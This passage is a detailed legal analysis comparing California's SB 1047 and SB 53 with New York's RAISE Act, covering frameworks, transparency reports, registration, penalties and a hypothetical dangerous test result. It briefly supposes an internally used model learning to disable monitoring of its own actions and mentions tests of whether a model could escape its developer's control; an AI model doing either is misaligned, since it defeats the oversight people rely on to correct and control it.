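- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
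- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

Nothing in that list concerns danger. A small company could release a model without ever testing whether it could help with weapons and still publish a complete report. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, the act's civil penalty also applies only to large developers.

A large frontier developer must also include in its report summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. This is the only place where SB 53 requires a company to publish what its tests found. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes large developers as obliged to conduct catastrophic risk assessments.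 The statute imposes that obligation indirectly. The report covers assessments conducted "pursuant to" the framework, so the framework determines how many there are, when they happen and how thorough they are.

Companies may include the report in a longer document, such as the system cards or model cards they already publish with new models. The statute encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

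The terms "deploy" and "substantially modified" limit when a report is due. To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the sharing is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers, or use it for its own work, without publishing a report. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has been substantially modified, but a smaller one has no framework and need not explain this anywhere. Because the report may be published at the same time as the model, nobody outside the company is guaranteed time to read the test results before the public can use the model.

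### Risks from a company's own use of its models

SB 53 has a separate rule for internal use, which does not count as deployment. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office in writing.

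The Assembly committee reasonably justified this duty on the grounds that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model reaches the public. For example, a model that a company uses to write its security software could learn to disable the monitoring of its own actions. The public would learn nothing about this from a transparency report until the company released the model, which might never happen.

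The public does not see these summaries. The text of the act in AGORA exempts them from California's public records law and requires the Office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It also lets state officials send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the governor, but that permission does not mention the internal-use summaries. The provisions on the summaries do not let the Office reject a summary, ask for the underlying assessment or restrict the use it describes.

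The committee's September analysis quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. The objection to the schedule had limited force, because a developer can propose a different one.

### False statements and redactions

Subdivision (e) forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The wording is not limited to the documents the act requires, so it could plausibly apply to an interview or a blog post.

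The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose Larkspur announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. If its chemists tested the model properly but missed something, the exception would probably protect the company. If the announcement rested on ten questions an intern wrote in an afternoon, the company might have sincerely believed it, but a court could find that belief unreasonable. This exception is perhaps the closest SB 53 comes to a standard of care, though it applies to what the company says about its testing and does not require the company to test.

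Under subdivision (f), a developer may redact its published documents without prior approval where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted version on request. The section does not require the developer to hand it over, though the five-year rule preserves it as evidence for an investigation.

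### What became of the duty of care

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's duty of reasonable care only in the legislative finding about developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court may use a finding to interpret an unclear provision, but a developer cannot violate one. If Larkspur fully complied with its vague framework and someone then used its model to make a weapon, the attorney general could ask under SB 53 whether Larkspur had published what the act requires, told the truth and followed its own rules. The act gives no basis for a penalty on the ground that the rules themselves were careless.

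### How the text reached this form

SB 53 contained none of these duties for its first six months. Senator Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and the spring versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) contain protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed the bill in that form on 28 May by 37 votes to none.

In June, the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 published a report recommending greater transparency. On 8 July Wiener added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the bill. It required every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing its testing and mitigations "in specific detail". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that Wiener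 ended one message announcing the change with "No liability".

The Assembly's privacy committee made the bill more demanding on 16 July. It thought that descriptions of tests and mitigations gave the public too little information about what the models could do. If developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' claims. Wiener agreed to require developers to publish their thresholds, say what they would do when a model reached each one, and state in every transparency report whether the model had reached any. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the bill's principle that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and "then they will have to follow them".

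The 2 September print of the bill added the words "comply with" to the duty to write a protocol, along with the $500 million revenue threshold (California Legislature, 2025). Three days later, amendments on the Assembly floor replaced the protocol with the framework and removed the words "in specific detail". These changes were large enough that the bill had to go back to committee, and the Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it on 11 September (CalMatters, 2025).

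| | July protocol, as the committee amended it | Enacted framework |
|---|---|---|
| Level of description | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Duty to follow it | Write, implement and publish | Write, implement, comply with and publish |
| Thresholds | The thresholds, how the developer tests for them, and what it will do at each | How the developer approaches defining and assessing them |
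| Checking by outsiders | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No equivalent |
| Test results at release | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Decision to release | The developer's reasoning, its process and the limits of its assessments | No equivalent in the transparency report |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
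| Internal-use assessments | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries to the state |
| False statements | Forbidden | Forbidden, with the good-faith exception |

According to the committee's September analysis, the later amendments narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, and most rows of the table are consistent with this. The most important cut was probably the July text's requirement that a company releasing a model above one of its own thresholds explain publicly why it thought this acceptable. The enacted text instead requires a summary of the results and of the steps the company took. However, the September text also added a yearly review and two new subjects, internal governance and review before extensive internal use, and it kept the explicit duty to comply.

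The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), prepared for the final Senate vote, still stated that developers must disclose capability thresholds in their reports and document mitigation steps when a model exceeds them. That describes the July protocol better than the text senators were voting on. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate then agreed to the amendments 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

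### Judging a company's framework against the ten subjects

The largest developers already had some of these practices in place. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The bill's sponsors told the Senate that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily. Anthropic and the sponsors both supported the bill and had reason to present it as a light burden, but the thresholds that Google and OpenAI had already reported support their claim on at least one of the ten subjects.

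It is easier to establish whether a developer has covered the required subjects than how well it has covered them. The committee had noted that existing model cards vary widely in detail and depth, which can make some models look safer than others. SB 53 gives large developers a common set of headings, but the word "approaches" still allows detail and depth to vary under each one.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* grades SB 53 itself, rather than companies' frameworks, against ten principles of its own on a four-level scale. Security, transparency and cooperation are rated "partial", five principles including safety and accountability are rated "vague", and data stewardship and explainability are rated "absent". The low ratings for safety and accountability reflect real omissions, chiefly that SB 53 contains no ban on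 deployment and does not require independent audits. The two "absent" ratings are less relevant to judging SB 53 as a law on catastrophic risk, because they concern matters it was not meant to regulate, such as the origin of training data.

Anyone scoring the companies' frameworks has to make a similar choice of standard. The statute lists subjects, and a scorer can count how many of them a framework addresses. But the statute has no scale for how well a framework addresses them, so a scorer who grades quality has to use their own standard. On a simple count, Marlow's specific promise and Larkspur's vague one would receive the same marks for thresholds, mitigations and review.

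## What did the RAISE Act require when passed, and what does it require now?

The RAISE Act that both houses of the New York legislature passed in June 2025 required the companies that spent the most on training to write a safety protocol, keep records of their tests, and hold back any model whose deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature has since rewritten the act. The new version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to hold a model back and otherwise follows California's SB 53 closely. Unlike SB 53, it also bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

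### The bill that passed in June 2025

The bill was S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly. Section 1421 of the final print from the New York State Legislature listed what a large developer had to do before deploying a frontier model:

- implement a written safety and security protocol;
- keep an unredacted copy, with every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years;
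- publish a redacted copy, send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and show them the protocol on request with only the redactions that federal law required;
- record the tests and results used in its assessments, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and keep those records for the same period;
- implement appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

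To meet the bill's definition of a protocol, a document had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if they worked, along with security measures able to resist sophisticated attackers. A thin or careless document arguably would not have qualified, so the attorney general could have challenged its content. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable argument against a framework that covers all ten subjects badly.

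The protocol also had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user. Computing power matters because some models solve harder problems when they can spend more computation on each answer, so a test at ordinary settings can understate what a well-funded user could achieve.

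The bill did not require the state or the developer to define a passing result in advance. Larkspur, the fictional company from the earlier examples, would have run its tests, recorded the scores, and then decided whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

### The ban on unsafe deployment

Subdivision 2 of section 1421 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Neither the bill nor the earlier SB 1047 defined "unreasonable risk".

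The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to train, develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. The ban therefore covered a company that never sold its model but used it to write the company's own software.

The bill softened the ban by attributing harm done by another person to the developer only if better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. If Larkspur had released a model behind the best filters available and a skilled attacker had still got past them, the company could have argued that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the attacker, which comes close to a defense of reasonable care. That argument would not have helped if the model had done the damage on its own, because the qualification applied only to human actors.

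The definition of critical harm also left out some serious misuse. Unless it involved weapons of mass destruction, a harm counted only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention". If a criminal had the model write attack code and then ran the attack himself, the damage would probably not have counted, however large it was.

Two prints of the RAISE Act appeared in June 2025, and summaries of the bill do not always make clear which one they follow. The ban has the same wording in both. The earlier print from the New York State Legislature also required a yearly audit by an independent third party, protected employees who reported dangers, and made a company that was about to become a large developer write a protocol before it began training. The legislature removed all three provisions before the vote, so a summary that attributes outside audits or whistleblower protection to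 the passed bill is describing the earlier print. The passed bill kept the "annual safety reviews" mentioned in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, but these were the developer's own reviews of its protocol.

The final print also dropped a requirement that a protocol be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The replacement required only that the protocol "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the article, a standard that is hard to interpret. The testing procedure still had to be detailed, but the developer's other promises could have been vague.

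The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. She could also have asked a court for an injunction, which might have ordered a developer to withdraw a model. Private citizens had no right to sue under the bill.

### Repeal and replacement

When Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint had some basis, because a developer could not have known in advance where a court would set the limit of reasonable risk.

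The New York State Senate's chapter amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026; S8828, Assembly companion A9449), replaced the original article. The second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The amendment also postponed the effective date to 1 January 2027, but apparently after the original date had passed. The bill Hochul signed on 19 December was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026. On a literal reading, the original article, including the ban, was therefore in force for about a week. This probably had no practical effect, because everyone involved knew the article was about to be replaced.

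| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Protocol with reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Framework describing "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects |
| Test results | Developer keeps replicable records | Developer publishes summaries in a transparency report |
| Safeguards | Developer must implement appropriate ones | Developer must follow its own framework |
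| Ban on deployment | If it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | If the developer has no current disclosure statement or has not paid |
| Use inside the company | Counts as deployment | Developer sends the state confidential risk summaries |
| Developers below the threshold for large ones | No duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| False statements | Forbidden if made knowingly | Forbidden unless made in good faith and reasonable |
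| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction | Available | Not mentioned |

The amendment weakened the state's power over a dangerous model but gave the public more information. The June bill did not require a developer to publish any test results. The developer had to record them, but officials had a right to see only the protocol, so the attorney general would presumably have needed an investigation or a lawsuit to see the results. Under the amended Act, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys the model.

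Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, correctly reports that the act no longer bans unsafe models, but is not quite right that it instead requires companies to provide a warning in their safety plans. The safety plan describes a company's rules for all its models, and the transparency report contains the results for a particular model. Neither document has to include a warning as such.

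The loss of the injunction may matter more than the lower penalties. A company with billions in revenue could pay a $10 million fine almost as easily as a $1 million one, but it could not as easily withstand a court order to switch off its main product. The amended Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general might find another legal basis for such an order.

### Where New York's text differs from SB 53

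In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the governor's announcement of the signing, Hochul presented the law as building on California's to create "a unified benchmark", while its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said that it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways". The duties on testing and disclosure support Hochul's description. New York's additions mostly concern what the state itself can do.

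SB 53 and New York's law list the same subjects for a developer's framework to cover, but SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster nonetheless describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

This difference could decide a case against a vague framework. Larkspur wrote that its leadership would consider "a range of evidence" and apply "proportionate safeguards". In California, that probably describes an approach, but New York's attorney general could argue that it describes nothing in detail. She can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A developer that uses one framework for both states would be wise to write it to New York's standard. No court has interpreted New York's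 wording yet, and a judge might decide that the legislature meant the two laws to work alike.

New York also gave its regulator some control over the summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule, but under New York's section 1422 the office must approve any schedule other than every three months. SB 53 does not mention sharing the summaries, while New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

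The duty is still narrower than some official descriptions of it. The state's list of requirements, reproduced in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, includes filing quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks. But the statute requires a summary of "any assessment" and leaves the assessments themselves to the developer's framework. If Larkspur's framework calls for one assessment of internal use a year, Larkspur might have nothing new to summarize in three of its four quarterly filings.

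Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. California protects whistleblowers more strongly, as World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* points out. New York's amended article has no section on employees.

### DIGIT and its power to make rules

The amended Act assigns its administration to an unnamed "office" within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. As Alston & Bird note, the department now has direct authority over AI companies outside finance. Hochul had announced a name for the office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026. Her plan for it went beyond the RAISE Act to include online safety, social media and algorithmic pricing, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*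 (2026). According to her office's July announcement, EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, DIGIT's first task concerns large frontier developers.

In New York, DIGIT receives incident reports and risk summaries, registers developers and collects their payments. From 2028 it must also write a yearly report for the governor and legislative leaders with anonymized incident information and any recommended changes to the Act. California divides comparable work between its Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports, and its Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions.

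Section 1429 also authorizes DIGIT to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. Examples in the section are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the transmission of frameworks to the office.

These powers probably do not extend to an evaluation gate, such as a rule forbidding the release of any model that scores above 20 per cent on a state weapons test. Such a rule would not implement any existing provision, because none restricts release based on a model's risk, and it would not be a reporting or publication requirement. Courts would probably strike it down, particularly since the legislature had just repealed a ban of that general kind.

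DIGIT might write a more modest rule that defines what it means to describe thresholds "in detail" and requires each developer to state which test it uses, which result crosses the threshold, and what the company does next. Larkspur would then have to replace its "range of evidence" with a number. It would still choose that number, but it would be legally bound by the framework containing it. Such a rule would bring back something close to the protocol in the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which had to state in advance which test results would be sufficient. Developers could object that the legislature left the choice of method to them, and the outcome is hard to predict.

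Any such rule would be easier to change than the statute, because a future governor could have DIGIT repeal it without a vote of the legislature.

### Section 1428: registration as a condition of release

Section 1428 is the only provision in either enacted law that expressly bars a company from releasing a model unless the company meets a condition. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its required share.

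The statement has to identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and each of its offices in New York;
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns at least 50 per cent;
- three people who can answer questions from the state.

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

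Nothing on the list concerns what a model can do. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could perhaps ask for more, such as a copy of the framework or a table of test results. The developer would still meet the condition by supplying the results, however bad they were. The section does not give DIGIT grounds for rejecting a complete statement, a waiting period to study it, or a power to suspend it. A licensing system would normally have at least grounds for rejection.

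Suppose that on 2 January 2027 Larkspur has a current statement on file and its tests show that its new model can give expert help in making a nerve agent. Section 1428 does not stop Larkspur from releasing the model, and whether anything else does depends on Larkspur's framework. Marlow's new model cannot give useful help with weapons, but because Marlow forgot to register, it breaks the law whenever the model answers a customer in Buffalo.

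The filing requirement applies before release because the section also covers developing and operating a model. Under the interpretation in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a company must file before it develops, deploys or operates a model. A company that trains its model in Texas and sells access to New Yorkers has to file because it is deploying the model partly in New York. A company that trains in New York has to file before training begins. The June 2025 bill required the protocol and safeguards before deployment but no filing before training.

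The section gives no grace period to a company that newly passes the $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold applies to the previous calendar year, so a start-up that earned $510 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Any model it was already running in New York would need a statement that day, possibly before the company had final revenue figures for 2027.

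#### Costs and penalties

Large developers pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, but the section does not specify whether those shares are equal or proportional to size. New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million for implementation, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the governor's September announcement. If eight developers split that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million.

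After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. DIGIT can also levy an amount equal to the assessments owed, so a company could not avoid its share of the costs by staying off the list.

The attorney general may have a stronger remedy in the Act's general penalty of up to $1 million. That penalty applies to a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, and a disclosure statement filed with DIGIT is arguably one. Section 1428 makes running a model without registration illegal, but it lists only financial consequences and does not provide for an order to stop operating.

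The penalty clause is also loosely drafted. It applies to anyone who runs "a large frontier model" in New York, but the Act does not define that term and elsewhere uses "large" to describe the developer. A court would probably read the clause to match the ban, but a company contesting a fine could raise the point.

Despite its limits, registration helps New York identify the companies its law covers. SB 53 does not require developers to identify themselves, so California's officials have to use public information about revenue and computing to work out which companies the law covers. New York will have a list, a named contact at each company and money to pay its staff. Rival companies and journalists will also be able to see who is missing from the list.

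### Implementation up to November 2026

On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA, existing Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already working on it, and the state planned to add more full-time staff in the following weeks and months.

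The registration portal opened on 10 November, and the department has directed large developers to register by 1 January 2027. The state can act against developers that fail to register, but a spokeswoman declined to explain how, according to Infobae. Hochul also opened a research center at Binghamton University the day the portal launched, which will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. A week later, the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit.

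The department's guidance now sets a deadline for the quarterly summaries, which the statute did not specify. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide published after the portal opened, reports that a developer must file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the first reporting period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April. The guide does not mention any proposed regulations under section 1429, so DIGIT has apparently begun by explaining the statute's existing duties and has not yet used its power to add new ones.

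### Proposals for further powers

Hochul is already discussing additions to the Act. At the September press conference, she raised the possibility of a "kill switch" for AI systems. Edwards reports the idea as covering both a company's and the government's ability to turn off a model in an emergency.

The first meaning is close to the full shutdown provision in SB 1047. A bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would similarly require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The second meaning would be a bigger change because it would let New York officials order the shutdown of a model already in use, a power that neither enacted law provides. The legislature would have to decide what evidence would justify such an order.

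When reporters asked Hochul whether she regretted the changes she had obtained to the June 2025 bill, she did not answer directly but said the law could be strengthened in the next legislative session, according to World Journal. The Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, has introduced two bills that would do so. One would require large frontier developers to undergo an independent review every year, much like the audit that the legislature removed in June 2025. The other would have the state set minimum standards for safety frameworks. If those standards covered capability thresholds, New York would for the first time have a say in where companies set them. Both bills were still in committee in late September.

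## What happens under each text when a test finds a dangerous capability?

None of the five main texts would automatically stop a company from releasing a model that failed its own safety test. Three of them limited release based on whether an "unreasonable risk" remained: SB 1047 as printed on 16 April 2024, SB 1047 as enrolled, and the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act forbid release only if the company's own framework does.

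### The case

Suppose each text were in force in 2027. An invented company, Calder, had $20 billion in revenue in 2026 and has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $300 million. These figures would put Calder under the heaviest duties of every text.

On 1 March, Calder finishes a test in which people with no laboratory training attempt 10 steps towards making a biological agent. They complete 2 steps with only the internet and 8 with the model's help. When Calder adds filters that block dangerous requests, the number falls to 3. Under Calder's framework, a model is dangerous if novices complete 5 or more steps with the unfiltered version. Calder also promises in the framework to release a dangerous model only behind safeguards that its safety board has approved. It plans to launch the model on 1 April.

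If the internet-only novices had also completed 8 steps, Calder could have argued under four of the texts that the model gave people only what they could get elsewhere. The original RAISE Act had no exception for public information, so under that text Calder would have had to argue that the model did not "materially enable" any harm.

A test result alone is not a reportable incident under any of the texts, so the deadlines for incident reports do not apply.

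### Calder holds the model back

Calder breaks no limit on release if it withholds the model from everyone, but the texts differ on whether officials learn about the 8.

The April 2024 bill would have required developers without the exemption to include the outcome of their capability testing in a yearly certificate. This duty did not depend on release, so Calder would have had to report the result to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office, even if the model never left its servers.

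The enrolled bill dropped that early warning. The attorney general would have received a statement only after Calder had released the model or begun using it internally. From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked Calder's compliance every year, but the bill did not require the audit report to include test results. An employee could also have gone to the attorney general. The bill would have protected employees who did so if they reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law.

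Under the other three texts, probably nobody outside the company learns the result. The original RAISE Act required Calder to keep test records but not to send them anywhere. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a transparency report only when a company deploys a model.

Calder might want to withhold the model from customers but let its own engineers use it. The release bans in the enrolled bill and the original RAISE Act covered internal use, so Calder would have had to decide whether the risk from that use was unreasonable. The two enacted laws allow internal use, but Calder would have to follow the framework and provide confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from that use. A test of how far the model helps novices build a weapon mainly concerns misuse by outsiders, so Calder could argue that the result does not belong in those summaries.

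### Calder releases the model with safeguards and publishes a summary

Calder's safety board approves the filters, and the company launches on 1 April.

Under the April 2024 bill, Calder could not have claimed the exemption, because completing 8 of the 10 steps came too close to a hazardous capability. It could still have launched the model with its safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained. That limit covered only hazardous capabilities the model actually had, so Calder could have argued that novices who fail at two of the ten steps have no weapon. The attorney general could have replied that outside experts might bring out the missing steps by modifying the model, and that the bill also counted capabilities brought out this way.

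Oddly, the Division would have received a passing model's results within 30 days of launch, but Calder's failing result only in the next yearly certificate.

**The enrolled bill.** With a score of 8 steps out of 10, Calder could hardly have concluded in its pre-release assessment that the model was incapable of materially enabling a critical harm. But the ban on release depended on how likely that harm was, and the score of 3 with the filters on would have helped Calder. The attorney general would have received the signed statement, including the outcome of the assessment, by 1 May. The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law but did not mention the statement, so a journalist could perhaps have obtained it.

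Under SB 53, Calder must publish its transparency report by 1 April, with summaries of the assessment and its results, so officials and the public learn at the same time. The act does not specify how precise a summary must be, so Calder might write "novices completed 8 of 10 steps" or only that the model crossed its biological threshold. The launch is lawful because Calder's framework allows the release of a dangerous model with approved safeguards. If Calder had promised never to release a dangerous model, the same launch would have been a violation.

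**The original RAISE Act.** Calder's filters would also have helped it under the bill's ban on unreasonable risk, because the bill held a developer responsible for someone else's misuse only if, among other things, that misuse was foreseeable and probable. The test result makes misuse easier to foresee but does not show that it was probable with the filters on. The bill did not require Calder to send the result to anyone or publish it, so the summary would have been voluntary.

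Under the amended RAISE Act, the outcome is the same as under SB 53, provided that Calder has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The amendment also dropped the "probable consequence" test (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Losing that test would have hurt Calder's defense under the original act, but it matters less now that the ban on risky releases is gone.

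The filters help Calder only while it runs the model on its own servers. If it published the weights, users could remove the filters, and the public would have a model that scores 8. Under the three texts with an unreasonable-risk standard, that release would have been much harder to defend. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it would be judged by whatever Calder's framework provides for open release.

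### Calder raises its threshold to 9 and then releases

On 31 March, Calder changes its framework so that a model counts as dangerous only if novices complete 9 steps. The model now falls below the threshold, and Calder launches it the next day without waiting for the safety board.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act probably allow this. Calder must publish the changed framework and a justification by 30 April. It must also have followed any revision procedure it set for itself, such as a vote of its directors.

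The rule against misleading statements is the main limit. If Calder's report describes the model as "below our threshold for dangerous capability" without saying that the threshold was 5 until the day before, either state's attorney general could call that misleading about how Calder manages catastrophic risk. Disclosing the old threshold, the new one and the score would be much safer legally and would not prevent the launch.

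The other three texts gave Calder less room:

- **The April 2024 bill** required a margin for safety in the protocol's tests, and a threshold of 9 out of 10 could hardly have provided one. Calder would have had to send the changed protocol to the Division within ten business days, and an exemption based on it would probably have failed.
- **The enrolled bill** gave Calder 30 days to publish the new protocol and send it to the attorney general, with no justification. The new threshold would not have affected the ban on release. It could, however, have counted against Calder when a court judged reasonable care.
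- **The original RAISE Act** required Calder to publish a materially changed protocol but set no deadline and asked for no justification. The ban would still have applied. Calder also had to keep dated records of its revisions, which would have shown that it moved the threshold after seeing the score.

The April bill's rule against unreasonable exemptions had a gap, because it was based on what rivals and official or testing bodies had identified, not on the threshold Calder had abandoned. The attorney general might therefore have needed to find a rival that treated 5 steps as dangerous, or to challenge the protocol directly.

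Calder chose the number 5, and none of the texts would have replaced it with a number set by the state. The April bill came closest in one respect, by directing the Division to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for the exemption, but only for the route that compared a model's general performance with that of a safer one. Under the enrolled bill, from 2027 California's Government Operations Agency would have issued yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If that guidance had recommended a limit of 5 steps, Calder would have had to consider it but could still have chosen 9.

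| | Holds the model back | Releases with safeguards and a summary | Raises the threshold to 9 and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Lawful; the state learns the result in a yearly certificate | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains; the state learns in a yearly certificate | Exemption probably invalid; same limit on release |
| SB 1047, enrolled | Lawful; the state learns nothing unless Calder uses the model | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk; attorney general learns within 30 days | Same limit on release; new protocol public within 30 days |
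| SB 53 | Lawful; the state receives at most a summary of internal-use risks | Lawful under Calder's framework; public learns at launch | Probably lawful; justification public within 30 days |
| RAISE Act as passed | Lawful; no one outside has to learn | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk; Calder keeps the records | Same limit on release; new protocol public, no deadline |
| RAISE Act as amended | Lawful; the state receives at most a summary of internal-use risks | Lawful under Calder's framework; public learns at launch | Probably lawful; justification public within 30 days |

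### Penalties and court orders

If Calder breaks the law, for example by launching without the filters its framework requires, and a court also finds the remaining risk unreasonable, the maximum penalties for a first violation differ by a factor of 30.

| | First violation | Later violation | Does the penalty require harm or an imminent threat? | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | At least $30 million | At least $90 million | No | Only in response to harm or an imminent threat |
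| SB 1047, enrolled | $30 million | $90 million | Yes | Available without that condition |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | No | No provision |
| RAISE Act as introduced | $15 million | $45 million | No | Available |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | $30 million | No | Available |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | No | No provision |

Both versions of SB 1047 capped the penalty at 10 per cent of a model's cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. The enrolled bill counted only the computing power used in training, priced at average cloud rates, so the caps for a $300 million training run would have been $30 million and $90 million. A company that trained on its own cheaper chips would not have had a lower cap. The April bill counted all development costs except labor, so spending on data, for instance, would have raised the cap.

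The two versions of SB 1047 also differed on which remedies required harm or an imminent threat. Under the April version, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for any violation, but a court could have granted an injunction or ordered Calder to delete the model only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The enrolled bill applied a similar condition to the penalty but not to the injunction.

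In Calder's case, the enrolled version would have been more useful to an attorney general who wanted to act early. If she had sued on 2 May, the day after the statement was due, with no sign that anyone was trying to misuse the model, she might well have recovered no penalty, but she could still have asked a court to take the model off the market. The judge would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable based on Calder's own test.

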